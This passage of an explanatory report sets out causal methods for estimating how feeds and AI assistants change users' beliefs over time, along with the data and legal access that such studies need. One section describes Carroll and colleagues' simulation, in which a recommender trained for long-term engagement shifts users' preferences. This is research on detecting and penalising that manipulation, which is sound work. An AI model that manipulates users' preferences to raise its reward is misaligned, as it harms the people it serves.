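The sum covers every possible history of clicks and the product covers every day. Few users share the same thirty-day history, so analysts use statistical models instead of a table of averages, a version called the parametric g-formula. The analyst fits one model that predicts each day's clicks from the past and another that predicts the final attitude from the whole history. A computer then simulates a user by setting the first day's exposure according to the policy, drawing that day's clicks from the first model, setting the next exposure, and continuing to the last day. The second model then predicts the user's final attitude. Averaging these predictions over many simulated users gives the result for one policy, and repeating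 the procedure gives the result for another. The R package *gfoRmula* carries out these steps.

An analyst can avoid modelling the clicks. *Hypothetical Estimands in Clinical Trials* describes a shortcut for studies that randomise the first treatment. In the example, the analyst could use a regression to predict what each of the 5,000 users exposed in week one would have reported if also exposed in week two, then average the predictions. The prediction is 57.50 for the 2,000 non-clickers and 61.67 for the 3,000 clickers, which again averages to 60. This works because the week-one exposure was randomly assigned, so the exposed users' actual clicks already reflect its effect on clicking. With many days, the analyst can work backwards in a similar way. The first regression predicts the final attitude with the last exposure set as the policy requires. Those predictions become the outcome of a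 regression for the day before, and so on back to the start.

### Inverse probability weighting

The second method does not model attitudes or clicks. It models the exposures, and weights users so that the feed's choices no longer depend on who clicked. Each user's weight is

W = 1 / [P(A₀) × P(A₁ | A₀, L)]

where the probabilities are those of the exposures the user actually received. In week one the probability is always 0.5. In week two it is 0.8 if the feed did what it usually does after that user's click or lack of one, and 0.2 if it did the opposite. The weights are therefore 1 / (0.5 × 0.8) = 2.5 for users with the usual exposure and 1 / (0.5 × 0.2) = 10 for users with the unusual one.

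Among the always-exposed, the 400 non-clickers each have a weight of 10 and count as 4,000 people, while the 2,400 clickers each have a weight of 2.5 and count as 6,000. Their weighted average attitude is 60. Among the never-exposed, the 2,400 non-clickers count as 6,000 people and the 400 clickers as 4,000, and their weighted average is 55. The difference is again 5 points.

*Marginal Structural Models and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Robins, Hernan and Brumback, 2000) describes the result as a pseudo-population, in which a person with a weight of 4 contributes four copies. People who received an exposure that was unlikely given their history stand in for similar people who did not receive it. In the pseudo-population, clickers and non-clickers are equally likely to be exposed in week two, so comparing averages is enough to estimate the effect.

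The same weights work for policies that depend on the user's behavior. For the policy that exposes everyone in week one and then only clickers, an analyst keeps the users whose exposures matched it: 2,400 clickers exposed twice and 1,600 non-clickers exposed once. Each has a weight of 2.5, and their weighted average is 58.8, as before.

**Marginal structural models.** Over thirty days, nearly all the possible sequences of exposure have no users to average. A marginal structural model deals with this by assuming that potential outcomes follow a simple pattern, for example

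E[Y(a₀, …, a_K)] = β₀ + β₁ × (number of exposed days)

The model is "structural" because it describes potential outcomes rather than observed ones, and "marginal" because it describes their average over the whole population. To estimate β₁, the analyst runs an ordinary regression of attitude on the number of exposed days, weighting each user by W. The analyst uses clicks to calculate the weights but leaves them out of the regression. This adjusts for clicks without the errors described above.

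In the two-week example, β₁ is 2.5 points per exposed week, which gives the correct 5 points for two weeks. But the model predicts an average of 57.5 after exposure in either week alone, when the true averages are 57 for week one and 58 for week two. Such errors can be large if, for example, only the last few days of exposure matter. *Causal Inference* suggests adding terms for recent exposure and for the square of total exposure, and testing whether they improve the fit.

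**Stabilised weights.** When past behaviour strongly predicts exposure, a few users can get very large weights and dominate the result. Robins and colleagues reduce this problem by replacing the 1 on top of the fraction with the probability of the user's exposures given only earlier exposures. In the example, 56% of users exposed in week one are also exposed in week two, so an always-exposed clicker has a weight of 0.56 / 0.8 = 0.7 and an always-exposed non-clicker has a weight of 0.56 / 0.2 = 2.8. The second weight is still four times the first, so the group's average is still 60. Stabilising helps when the analyst uses a model, such as the one above, to combine many exposure sequences. It is essential when exposure is continuous, like minutes of political video, because unstabilised weights then give estimates with infinite variance.

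These stabilised weights are unsuitable for studying a policy that responds to clicks. For the policy that exposes only clickers in week two, they give 59.2 instead of 58.8. The top of the fraction depends on the second exposure, which the policy ties to clicking, so the weights distort the balance between clickers and non-clickers.

Weighting can also account for people who stop using the app or skip the final survey. *Causal Inference* treats staying in the study as another exposure that varies over time, and estimates what the effect would have been if nobody had left. If half the users with a certain history answer the survey, each one who answers is counted twice. This removes the bias caused by people leaving if, among users with the same recorded history, those who left would have answered similarly to those who stayed.

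### G-estimation

The third method estimates the effect of one exposure at a time, starting with the last. According to *Causal evidence in health decision making*, Robins first applied it in 1992, to the effect of preventive treatment for a form of pneumonia on the survival of people with AIDS. The method relies on a structural nested model, which has one equation for each exposure. For the feed, the equations are

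Week two: E[Y(a₀, a₁) − Y(a₀, 0) | A₀ = a₀, L, A₁ = a₁] = ψ₁a₁

Week one: E[Y(a₀, 0) − Y(0, 0) | A₀ = a₀] = ψ₀a₀

Each equation describes the effect of a final "blip" of exposure with none afterwards. ψ₁ is the effect of exposure in week two, and ψ₀ is the effect of exposure in week one when there is none in week two. Each equation here assumes that its effect is the same for every history.

The analyst finds ψ₁ by trying different values, subtracting each one from the attitude of every user exposed in week two. The right value removes the whole effect of that exposure. Among users who match on week-one exposure and on whether they clicked, those exposed in week two should then have the same average attitude as the rest. For non-clickers who were unexposed in week one, the average is 56.33 among those exposed in week two and 53.33 among the rest. Subtracting 3 makes these averages equal,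 while subtracting 2 leaves the exposed users 1 point higher and subtracting 4 leaves them 1 point lower. The other three pairs of rows in the table also give 3.

Next, she removes the effect of week two by subtracting 3 points from everyone exposed that week. Users exposed in week one now average 54.50 if they did not click and 58.67 if they did, or 57 overall. Users unexposed in week one average 53.33 and 57.50, or 55 overall. The difference between the overall averages is ψ₀ = 2. The coin toss already made the two groups comparable, so she does not need to adjust this comparison for clicks and avoids the regression's error. The cumulative effect is 3 + 2 = 5.

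Without the subtraction, comparing the two week-one groups gives 2.36 points, because exposure in week one led to more clicks and therefore more exposure in week two. That figure correctly estimates a different effect, that of a week of extra clips if the feed then responds as usual.

If no coin toss decided the first exposure, analysts must adjust for anything recorded beforehand that influenced it. With many exposures, they repeat the two steps for each one, working from the last back to the first. For each candidate value of the effect, they can fit a model that predicts exposure from the user's history and the adjusted attitude. They then choose the value for which the adjusted attitude adds nothing to the prediction. *Estimating long‐term treatment effects in observational data* describes a simpler version that uses ordinary regression. This version estimates the short-term effect while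 adjusting for the estimated propensity, subtracts that effect from the outcomes, and then estimates the additional effect of earlier treatment.

Structural nested models can also show how an effect depends on a user's situation at the time. Suppose exposure in week two raised support by 4 points among people who had clicked and by 1 point among those who had not. The analyst would give the two groups separate values of ψ₁. Calculating the cumulative effect would also require the share of people who click when exposed. If that share were 60%, the average week-two effect would be 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.8 points, and adding the 2 points from week one would give a total of 4.8. A marginal structural model can only separate users by characteristics they had at the start, such as age. A researcher who wants to know whether clips are more persuasive when someone is already lonely or angry therefore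 has a reason to prefer g-estimation.

### Doubly robust estimation

Doubly robust methods combine a model of the outcome with a model of the exposures, and give the right answer in large samples if either model is right. Suppose the outcome model in the example wrongly ignores clicks and predicts 61.07 for everyone who is always exposed. The true averages are 57.50 for non-clickers and 61.67 for clickers, so the model's errors are −3.57 and +0.60. With the correct weights, non-clickers count as 4,000 people and clickers as 6,000, so the average error is −1.07, and adding it to the prediction gives 60. If instead the outcome model is right and the weights are wrong, the errors average zero in each group, so the wrong weights do not bias the estimate. With many exposures, some of these methods also work if the exposure model is right up to a certain day and the outcome model is right from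 then on. *Causal Inference* presents one that works backwards through a series of regressions and includes each user's weight as a predictor. These methods do not prevent bias if both models are wrong on the same days, or if the log omits an important confounder.

### What each method must get right over long histories

With two weeks and one click, all three methods can use simple averages. With months of data they need models, and the models differ.

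| Method | What the analyst must model correctly | How it goes wrong over long histories |
|---|---|---|
| Parametric g-formula | How clicks follow from earlier exposure and clicks; how attitude depends on the whole history | Small daily errors build up in the simulation |
| Weighting with a marginal structural model | The probability of each exposure given the history; how average attitude depends on the sequence of exposures | A few users get enormous weights |
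| G-estimation | The effect of each exposure given the history; the probability of each exposure | Errors in later effects distort earlier ones |

The g-formula simulates each day from the one before, so errors in the model compound. Suppose a week of political clips makes someone click more, and 95% of the increase carries over from each day to the next. If the model estimates 97% instead, it will predict that 40% of the increase remains after thirty days, when the true figure is 21%. The simulation would then expose people to such clips too often and probably overstate the cumulative effect.

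In theory, the g-formula can also find an effect that does not exist, even in a perfectly randomised study. Statisticians call this the g-null paradox. Clicks depend on exposure and predict attitudes, so when the true effect is zero, the two parts of the formula must cancel exactly to give the right answer. Robins and Larry Wasserman showed in 1997 that the usual simple models generally cannot cancel exactly when the confounder is discrete, such as click or no click. *Causal Inference* notes that studies using the method have still found null effects, presumably because the bias is small compared with random variation. Very large logs leave little random variation, so the paradox could matter more for a platform than for a hospital. Marginal structural models and structural nested models avoid it because setting their effect parameters to zero correctly represents no effect.

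Weights can become extreme over many days because weighting multiplies probabilities. If the feed in the example chose daily with the same 80% and 20% odds, each unlikely choice would multiply a user's weight by four relative to a likely one. Over thirty days, a typical user would get six unlikely choices, and a user with ten would count about a million times as much as a user with none. Analysts often cap the largest weights, but this brings back some of the confounding. In the two-week example, capping weights at 5 instead of 10 changes the estimate from 5 points to 6.25.

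Long sequences of the same exposure also become rare. If the pattern of clicks and exposures in the example continued daily for thirty days, only about one user in 290,000 would be exposed every day. The estimate for "always exposed" would then depend almost entirely on the marginal structural model's assumption about how exposures add up.

In *Learning Causality for Longitudinal Data*, El Bouchattaoui (2025) tested methods on simulated cancer patients, with training sequences of up to 60 steps. Marginal structural models had such high prediction errors that he left them out of a plot of the results. He proposes recurrent neural networks, which can summarise long histories. But the test measured predictions of individual patients' outcomes, and marginal structural models are designed to estimate averages, so it does not show how badly they would estimate a feed's average effect.

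In g-estimation, an error in the estimate for a later period also biases the estimates for earlier ones. Suppose the analyst assumed the wrong pattern for the effect of week two and estimated 4 points instead of 3. Subtracting 4 removes too much from users exposed in week two. Users exposed in week one were more likely to be among them, so the estimate for week one falls from 2 to 1.88, and the total is 5.88 instead of 5. The week-one error is small because week-one exposure changes the chance of week-two exposure by only 12 percentage points. It would be larger if early exposure strongly determined later exposure, or if errors from many later periods added up.

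G-estimation has an advantage over weighting when some users' exposure never varies, for example because the feed always shows political clips to people who click on them daily. Weighting needs similar users who weren't shown the clips, and there are none. A structural nested model can estimate the effect from users whose exposure did vary and apply it to the others, though the result depends on the assumption that the effect is the same in both groups.

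Researchers choose among the methods partly for non-statistical reasons. *Methodologies for the Emulation of Biomarker-Guided Trials Using Observational Data*, a systematic review of medical research, found that 40% of the applied studies it examined used weighting with a marginal structural model and 9% used the parametric g-formula. *Understanding Marginal Structural Models for Time-Varying Exposures* describes g-estimation as superior in theory and attributes its rare use to background theory that is difficult and parameters that are hard to interpret.

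Using more than one method can reveal errors. The g-formula and weighting give identical answers when both use simple averages. If they use models instead and their answers differ by more than chance, at least one model is wrong. *Causal Inference* recommends always computing both and re-examining the models if they disagree. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both models may be biased in the same direction and the methods all depend on what the platform recorded. If the log in the example had no column for clicks, all three methods would give the crude answer of 7.1.

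## What the methods assume and what data they need

G-methods can estimate a cumulative effect from a usage log only under four assumptions: sequential exchangeability, positivity, consistency and no interference. A company that runs a feed or an assistant can make some of these assumptions true by design, which a hospital usually can't. Doing so requires records that companies often don't keep and outsiders can rarely obtain.

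### Sequential exchangeability

Sequential exchangeability means that, among users with the same recorded history, those who see political clips today and those who don't would have ended up with the same average attitudes if both groups had seen the same content. This assumption is often doubtful in medicine, where a doctor may prescribe a drug because a patient looks frail and never write that down.

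A recommender's choice depends only on its inputs (such as past clicks, location and time of day), its current parameters and sometimes a random number. Dana's interest in politics can affect what the feed shows her only through those inputs. If the log records all of them, users with the same logged inputs see different clips only by chance.

The operator can also save the propensity itself, which is enough for inverse probability weighting even if the log omits the inputs. In the two-week example, an analyst who knew that a user's second exposure had a probability of 0.8 wouldn't need to know whether she had clicked to use weighting, but would still need the clicks to use the g-formula.

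The same reasoning applies to an assistant, whose reply depends on its instructions, anything it has stored about the user, the conversation so far and some random draws. Fresh and Shin warn that adjusting for the conversation may leave confounding, because a user's changing beliefs or engagement could influence both the later messages and the outcome. This is a serious problem for a researcher who has only the transcript or reduces it to a summary. Adjusting for a log of the complete input removes this confounding, because beliefs can influence the reply only through what the model receives. However, almost every conversation is unique, so there is nobody to compare a user with. Grouping similar conversations solves this but may reintroduce some confounding.

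The assumption fails when the log is missing an input. For example, a platform might rank clips partly by what a user's friends watch, but give researchers only the user's own clicks. Profiles also change, so a profile saved in June may not match the one the system used in March. Saving the inputs, or the propensity, each time the system makes a choice fixes this.

No such record exists for the user's own choices, because the company doesn't know the probability that someone will open the app at a given time or ask a particular question. When the aim is to estimate the effect of a feed's policy, opening the app can depend on unrecorded interests without causing bias, because it is one more event in the history, like the click in the two-week example. But when the aim is to estimate the effect of watching an hour a day, or of asking an assistant about politics every evening, the user's choice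 is itself the exposure, and it is confounded in the same way as minutes of use in Fang and colleagues' ChatGPT trial. Even a perfect log is therefore much better evidence about the effects of changing a system than about the effects of using it more.

### Positivity

Positivity requires that every exposure being compared had some chance of occurring for every kind of history. A feed that always shows the top-ranked clip violates this assumption, and an assistant whose instructions rule out certain replies can violate it too. In an example from Fresh and Shin, a user keeps expressing distrust of elections and the chatbot always answers politely. Data from such conversations can't show what a rude answer would have done.

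Randomness in each choice doesn't solve the problem over long periods. Suppose a policy of interest matches the logged choice with probability 1/2 at each of 30 steps. The share of users who follow it throughout is

(1/2)³⁰ = 1 / 1,073,741,824

or about one in a billion. A platform with 100 million users would probably not have even one.

Researchers can shorten the horizon to ten days. One user in 1,024 then follows the policy, or nearly 98,000 of the 100 million, but a ten-day effect doesn't show how the next twenty days add to it. Researchers can also use coarser exposure categories, such as weeks with mostly political clips and weeks with few. With four weekly steps and a probability of 1/2 at each, one user in 16 follows the policy, but each category covers a wider range of experiences. Fresh and Shin suggest grouping histories similarly, such as by sorting conversations into low, medium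 and high civility, and note that wider groups require stronger assumptions.

The third option is to study a small change to the existing policy. Suppose the feed now shows political clips on a random half of days, and an analyst wants to know what would happen if it showed them with probability *p*. Each user's weight is multiplied by *p*/0.5 for every political day and by (1 − *p*)/0.5 for every other day. A standard approximation gives the effective sample size, meaning the number of unweighted users who would provide about the same precision. For *n* users over 30 days it is

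*n* / (2[*p*² + (1 − *p*)²])³⁰

| New daily chance of political clips | Effective sample from 1 million users |
|---|---|
| 55% | 742,000 |
| 60% | 308,000 |
| 75% | 1,200 |
| 100% | 0.001 |

However, small changes usually have small effects. Going from 50% to 60% adds three political days a month. If each day raises support for tighter borders by a lasting 0.02 points, the total effect is 0.06 points. A million users would be enough to detect that, but few platforms have survey answers from that many. With 10,000 respondents whose answers have an SD of 2.5 points, the standard error would be about 0.04, too large to distinguish the effect from zero.

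### Consistency and no interference

Consistency means that the outcome a user reports is her potential outcome under the exposure recorded in the log. This requires a well-defined exposure. A category such as "political clips" may include both a campaign speech and a comedian's joke, and the mix may change between March and June. The estimate is then an average over the mix the feed showed, and may not hold for another mix.

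A company can change an assistant's model, instructions or memory without changing the product's name. Two people who use the same version on the same day may also get different replies because the assistant has stored different facts about them. Researchers need the content of each exposure, along with the model version, instructions, randomness setting and memory state behind it. A log that starts in June is incomplete if a reply that month can draw on something the user said in March.

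The no-interference assumption is that one user's exposure doesn't affect another's outcome. It fails when a model applies what it learns from one user to others, or when a user forwards a clip to her brother. A record of who is connected to whom lets analysts account for friends' exposure. A record of when each model was updated, and on whose data, lets them limit a comparison to a period when the policy didn't change. Neither record covers what users tell each other offline.

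### Choosing a time interval

Even when a log records events to the second, an analyst has to decide whether one step in the analysis is a reply, a session, a day or a week. *Partitioning Time in Target Trial Emulation* (Tankpinou Zoumenou, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) examines this choice for medical records.

If the time intervals in the data are too wide, two variables can affect each other within a single interval. Over a year, for example, a diabetes drug changes a patient's blood sugar, and the new blood sugar level changes the prescription. Tankpinou Zoumenou and colleagues prove that with such a loop, the treatment's effect cannot be identified without further assumptions, because different effects could produce exactly the same data, however much of it is collected. Feeds can adapt far faster than prescriptions. In the TikTok audit described earlier, the share of matching videos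 usually jumped within the first 200 videos, so even a daily summary could hide several rounds of feedback.

Wide intervals can also leave the exposure undefined. In the two-week example, the average is 57 with exposure in week one alone and 58 with exposure in week two alone. If an analyst merged the weeks and recorded only "one week of exposure", there would be no single average for that exposure.

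Shorter time intervals increase the number of possible histories. If the data record whether a user clicked each day, there are 2³⁰ possible histories in a 30-day month. With hourly records, there are 2⁷²⁰. Estimates become less precise unless the analyst adds assumptions, for example that a click affects only the next few days. Shorter intervals also add steps, so even fewer users follow a given policy throughout.

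The order of events within an interval also matters, especially when the outcome ends the exposure, as death ends treatment and quitting ends use of an app. Tankpinou Zoumenou and colleagues simulated patients whose survival improved by 16.1 percentage points with treatment. When treatment took effect in the same interval it was given, a standard weighting method underestimated the benefit by 9.8 points because it assumed that deaths in each interval came before treatment. For a feed, exact timestamps would usually show the order of events.

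Tankpinou Zoumenou and colleagues recommend choosing intervals by how fast the process changes rather than how finely it was recorded. This suggests one interval per session for a feed that selects new clips each time the user opens the app, and one per reply for an assistant. At one interval per reply, a month of conversation is very hard to analyse.

### Logging what the system could have shown

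Companies rarely log the probability of each choice the system makes, partly because calculating it for a large catalogue takes a lot of computation. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (Athey, Imbens and Ji, 2026) proposes a record that takes less computation, called logged counterfactual exposures. For each item a user saw, the company also logs one item the system could have shown instead, and how likely that item was relative to the one shown.

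Suppose a feed selects two clips for each user and tosses a coin to decide which one to show. Some clips are angry and some are calm. Half of the 10,000 users have an unrecorded interest in politics. After a calm clip, interested users average 7 on the border scale and the others average 5. An angry clip leaves anyone 0.2 points higher than a calm one would. The feed selects angry clips more often for interested users:

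| Clips selected | Interested users | Other users |
|---|---|---|
| Both angry | 2,500 | 500 |
| One angry, one calm | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Both calm | 500 | 3,500 |

Users who saw an angry clip average 6.76, compared with 5.55 for users who saw a calm one. The difference of 1.2 points is six times the true effect, because most users who saw angry clips were interested in politics. The analyst can't adjust for that interest because nobody recorded it.

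Now consider only the 3,000 users with one clip of each kind. The coin showed the angry clip to 1,500 of them and the calm clip to the other 1,500, and two-thirds of each group are interested in politics. Their averages are 6.53 and 6.33, which gives the correct difference of 0.2. In general, the estimate is

E[Y | angry shown, calm not shown] − E[Y | calm shown, angry not shown]

This works because a user's hidden traits can influence which two clips the feed selects, but not which of the two it then shows. The unseen clip has no effect on the user, but it lets the analyst identify people who faced the same kind of choice. The analyst has to drop users with two angry or two calm clips, because comparing those two groups would bring the confounding back.

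If the two clips in a pair aren't equally likely to be shown, the analyst uses inverse probability weights. Suppose the feed shows the angry clip of a mixed pair to 80% of users interested in politics and 40% of the others. The unweighted difference among these users is then 1.0 points, and the weighted difference is again 0.2. The analyst can calculate the weights from the logged probabilities without knowing which users are interested in politics.

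When nobody logged the probability, an analyst may be able to estimate it by running the system again on the same input. Athey and colleagues suggest repeating this until the kind of item the user saw has come up a set number of times, such as five. If that takes eight runs, the weight is 8/5 = 1.6. Weights calculated this way are correct on average. To avoid extreme weights, the analyst should first exclude users for whom one kind of item is nearly certain.

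This is easier for assistants than for recommenders. Some providers report the probability of each piece of text a model generates, and many older models can still be rerun. Recommenders may change so often that a rerun next month would follow a different rule. Many recommenders keep a list of the items they considered, but an item on that list is useful only if it had a real chance of appearing, and the runner-up has no chance in a feed that always shows the top-ranked clip. Athey and colleagues suggest checking the reruns against the original log. Among users whose reruns produced an angry clip 70% of the time, about 70% should have seen one in that log.

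The resulting estimate, called a conditional treatment-averaged causal effect, averages over users and over the pairs of items that the system selected for them. It describes the effect of angry clips as this feed supplies them, so if those clips also tend to be shorter or come from more famous creators, the estimate includes the effects of length and fame. A company deciding whether to show more angry clips may want that combined effect, but a psychologist studying anger would not. The estimate also leaves out users for whom the feed selected only one kind of clip. They make up 7,000 of the 10,000 users in the example, and worries about long-term personalisation often concern people like them.

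Athey and colleagues deliberately set aside how exposures depend on earlier ones, so their method does not estimate a cumulative effect either. If the outcome is a survey a month later, the method estimates the effect of one clip followed by whatever the feed shows next. Adding up such effects counts some exposures twice. In the two-week example, adding the 2.36 points from a week of clips followed by the feed's usual behaviour to the 3 points from week two gives 5.36 instead of 5. To estimate the cumulative effect, an analyst would need the propensity at every step, perhaps from reruns, and would have to combine the steps with a g-method. With thirty steps, she would still face the positivity problem.

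### Measuring beliefs over time

Logs record users' behaviour, so researchers have to measure beliefs separately, and more than once. They can survey users, or have a model infer a score from what users write. Mitchell and colleagues describe growing interest in the second approach, which requires no questionnaires and can score every conversation. But they warn that such scores may not measure what they are named for. A loneliness score, for example, could miss people who are lonely but never mention it. They also warn that a score may work only in the context it was developed for.

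Errors that differ between policies are especially damaging. Suppose a model scores users 0.3 points higher on support for tighter borders whenever they repeat an assistant's phrases. If 60% of one assistant's users do this and 20% of another's, the average scores will differ by 0.12 points even if nobody's beliefs have changed. Random errors would make the estimate less precise but wouldn't bias it. Inferred scores also exist only for people who bring up the subject, and the assistant may influence who does.

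Surveys are therefore the safer main outcome, but people may hide their views, and answering the same questions repeatedly may make them think harder about the topic. Mitchell and colleagues add that participants who know researchers are reading their chats may use a chatbot differently. Inferred scores can fill the gaps between surveys if researchers have checked them against survey answers under each policy they compare.

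The surveys should be independent of the platform. Researchers who contact participants directly can still reach those who have deleted the app. Running the surveys separately also keeps the answers out of the system's inputs, so a feed can't start showing Dana different clips because of what she told the researchers.

Long studies lose participants. Mitchell and colleagues list controlled studies of chatbots that lasted between three and twelve weeks, and they name dropout as a main limitation of the design. Suppose a feed moves 200 of 1,000 users by 2 points and leaves the rest unchanged, an average effect of 0.4. If half of those who moved stop answering surveys, the average among the remaining 900 is 0.22. A survey taken before they dropped out could solve this by showing who had already moved. Each remaining user who moved would then count twice, which brings the estimate back to 0.4.

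Researchers should record when a person stops using the app separately from when they leave the study. Quitting the app may be an effect of the policy, and researchers can still measure the person's beliefs afterward, whereas leaving the study only results in missing data.

### Who can obtain the data

A study of cumulative effects based on usage logs needs at least the following records.

| Record | Why researchers need it | Who usually has it |
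|---|---|---|
| Each exposure, with its content and time | To define what they are comparing | The company |
| Propensities, or the means to rerun the system | To separate the system's choices from users' traits | Often nobody |
| Model version, instructions and memory state | To know which policy was running | The company |
| User actions, including opening the app and searching | To account for time-varying confounders | The company, and partly the user |
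| Repeated measures of belief, independent of the platform | To have an outcome other than behaviour | Researchers who run surveys |
| Dates of leaving the app and the survey | To correct for dropout | The company and the researchers |

Mitchell and colleagues note that private companies own the vast majority of long-term records of everyday chatbot use. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (2022) lets approved researchers request unpublished data from large platforms. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) explain the conditions. The right covers only services that the European Commission has designated as very large, meaning those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Applicants must belong to a research institution, be independent of commercial interests, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. Their projects must concern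 "systemic risks" in the EU, which include harm to elections, public debate and mental well-being.

Researchers have been able to apply for access to platform data since 29 October 2025. A national regulator has 80 working days (about four months) to send the platform a formal request or explain why it won't. The regulator can extend that deadline, and may require researchers to work inside a secure computing environment without taking a copy of the data.

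The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 1.7.2025* (2025), which sets out the procedure, gives examples of data that researchers can request, including individual users' histories of exposure and engagement, the data a platform uses to personalise recommendations, and the results of its experiments. That would supply much of the table. But the right covers only data that companies hold, and a platform can ask the regulator to amend a request on the ground that the data don't exist. A company that never saved its propensities may have none to provide. The logs also don't record beliefs, so researchers would have to survey users and find a lawful way to match the answers to users' accounts.

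Access has been slow in practice. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) describes legal, technical and organisational barriers that still hinder research. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, the Commission preliminarily found that X (in 2024) and TikTok and Meta (in October 2025) had failed to give researchers proper access even to public data.

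It is only partly settled whether Article 40 applies to AI assistants. The European Commission has classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine and given OpenAI until January 2027 to meet the additional obligations (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, press release, 31 August 2026). Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Most people also use ChatGPT for conversations that may not involve a web search. The law requires OpenAI to assess risks from its service and "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for including the chat function. Until regulators or courts decide, researchers can't count on getting the conversations that matter most here, such as months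 of personal advice. Article 40 does not apply to assistants that the Commission has not designated.

Researchers don't need the company's permission to use data donation. Users export their chat histories and share them with researchers, often after removing identifying details. Researchers can also survey these users, so they have data on each person's exposures, actions and beliefs. However, donors are volunteers and may differ from other users. An exported chat may also lack the assistant's hidden instructions, its memory state and the probabilities with which it chose its responses. Without those, researchers can't reliably rerun the conversation to find out what else the assistant might have said.

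Researchers can also build their own assistant on a model with downloadable weights. They can then log every item in the table and, as Athey and colleagues note, keep the same version running indefinitely. But participants might use a research tool for different purposes, and less often, than an assistant they had chosen themselves.

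## Estimates from usage logs and simulated users

Few researchers can obtain all the records needed to measure a cumulative effect. Most studies that estimate influence without a new experiment use only some of these records, such as clicks without measures of belief or conversations without a comparison group. Others replace real users with simulated ones.

### Predicting preference shifts before deployment

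Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, set out what seems to be the first full procedure for predicting how a new recommender would change its users. They worry about recommenders trained to maximise engagement over many sessions. Such a system can raise its score by making people easier to please, for instance by moving them towards a topic with plenty of content. The procedure has three steps:

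1. **Learn how preferences change.** A neural network takes in everything a user has seen and chosen so far and outputs an estimate of her current preferences. Nobody can observe those, so the researchers assume a choice model, which is a formula for the probability that someone with given preferences picks each item on a list. They train the network until its estimates, put through the formula, predict the choices in the logs.
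2. **Simulate the new recommender.** The recommender offers a list, the model draws a choice, the network updates its estimate of the user's preferences, and the cycle repeats.
3. **Penalise unwanted shifts.** The researchers train the recommender on these simulated users. It loses reward if the items people choose would have appealed less to them under "safe shifts", meaning their initial preferences or those they would have developed with random recommendations.

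The second step closely resembles the parametric g-formula, which also simulates users' behaviour one step at a time under a new policy. But the g-formula predicts an attitude that real users reported, whereas this procedure predicts a preference inferred from choices, so its result depends on the choice model. Suppose a redesign moves political clips to the top of the screen, and Dana starts choosing one in three of them instead of one in four. If the choice model ignores position, her new choices would be counted as a change in her preferences. Carroll and colleagues still got good estimates with one incorrect choice model, but other errors in the model could make them less accurate.

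Carroll and colleagues studied only simulated users, whose preferences are angles on a circle and all start near 130 degrees. Users drift towards preferences that they expect the recommender to satisfy, a rule adapted from an economic theory. The researchers made users' choices more predictable when their preferences were around 80 or 270 degrees, so a recommender could gain engagement by shifting preferences towards those angles. They generated 10,000 histories of ten steps each and trained a network on 7,500 of them to estimate users' preferences. Its estimates were almost as good as those from a calculation that used the simulation's true rules.

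The table shows how much value users got from the items they chose, judged by three sets of preferences. The recommenders in the table trained directly on the simulated users, without the learned model.

| Recommender | Value by current preferences | Value by initial preferences | Value by preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
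| Maximises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Maximises long-term engagement, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender produced the most engagement, but its users ended up choosing items that would have been worthless to them at the start. The penalty prevented most of this but reduced engagement by about 30%.

A company can't see its users' true preferences, so it would have to train and evaluate its recommender on the learned model. The penalty still worked when Carroll and colleagues did this. The learned model also ranked the recommenders with and without the penalty correctly, but it badly underestimated the harm from the one without it, which shifted users more. Measured by the preferences users would have under random recommendations, the value of that recommender's items was −1.83, but the model estimated it at 1.48. A likely reason is poor positivity,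 because that recommender led users into histories that were rare in the training data.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the simulation so that a long-term recommender would manipulate its users. Their results show that the procedure can detect a shift in users' preferences, but they don't show how often real recommenders cause one.

Later simulations use language models to play the users. In *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks*, a 2026 study, polarisation was higher with recommendations than without, but recommendations also gave users more posts to read at each step. When the researchers stopped each run with recommendations at the total number of exposures in the run without them, after an average of 113 steps instead of 200, the difference in polarisation was smaller but did not disappear. The first comparison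 includes the effect of seeing more posts, as the cumulative effect does, while the second comes closer to isolating the effect of which posts users see. Neither comparison shows whether people change their minds in the way language models do.

### Correcting for feedback while holding preferences fixed

Engineers also apply causal methods to logs to improve recommendations. Krauth and colleagues propose causal adjustment for feedback loops, a form of inverse probability weighting for training a recommender on data that its earlier recommendations helped to produce. A rating counts for more if the system was unlikely to recommend that item, given its estimate of the user's taste at the time.

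Many recommenders never show a user the same film twice, so they have zero probability of recommending a film she has already seen. This violates positivity, the assumption that every possible recommendation has a nonzero probability. Krauth and colleagues replace the missing rating with the one she gave when she saw the film. In a test with 3,000 simulated users, their method reduced the average squared error of predicted ratings from 2.00 to 1.82.

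The gap-filling step relies on the earlier assumption that users' true preferences are fixed, because an old rating can stand in for a new one only if the user would still give it. Suppose a month of political clips raises the rating Dana would give to campaign documentaries from three stars to five. If she rates one before that month and a similar one after it, the method treats the ratings as two imprecise readings of a constant taste of about four stars, so the change doesn't show up in the analysis.

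Krauth and colleagues also describe an extension in which preferences drift over time. But the drift depends only on the date, so Dana's preferences would drift in the same way whatever the feed showed her. Both versions therefore assume that recommendations don't affect preferences.

More recent work has mostly refined the weights. *Debiasing Sequential Recommendation with Time-aware Inverse Propensity Scoring* (2026) accounts for when each exposure happened, but it still models clicks. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (2025) points out that companies often create confounding themselves. For example, if a company's feed chooses clips using past clicks and location, but its engineers train a new model on past clicks alone, location confounds the new model's estimates even though the company has recorded it.

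### The effect of one item on clicks on another

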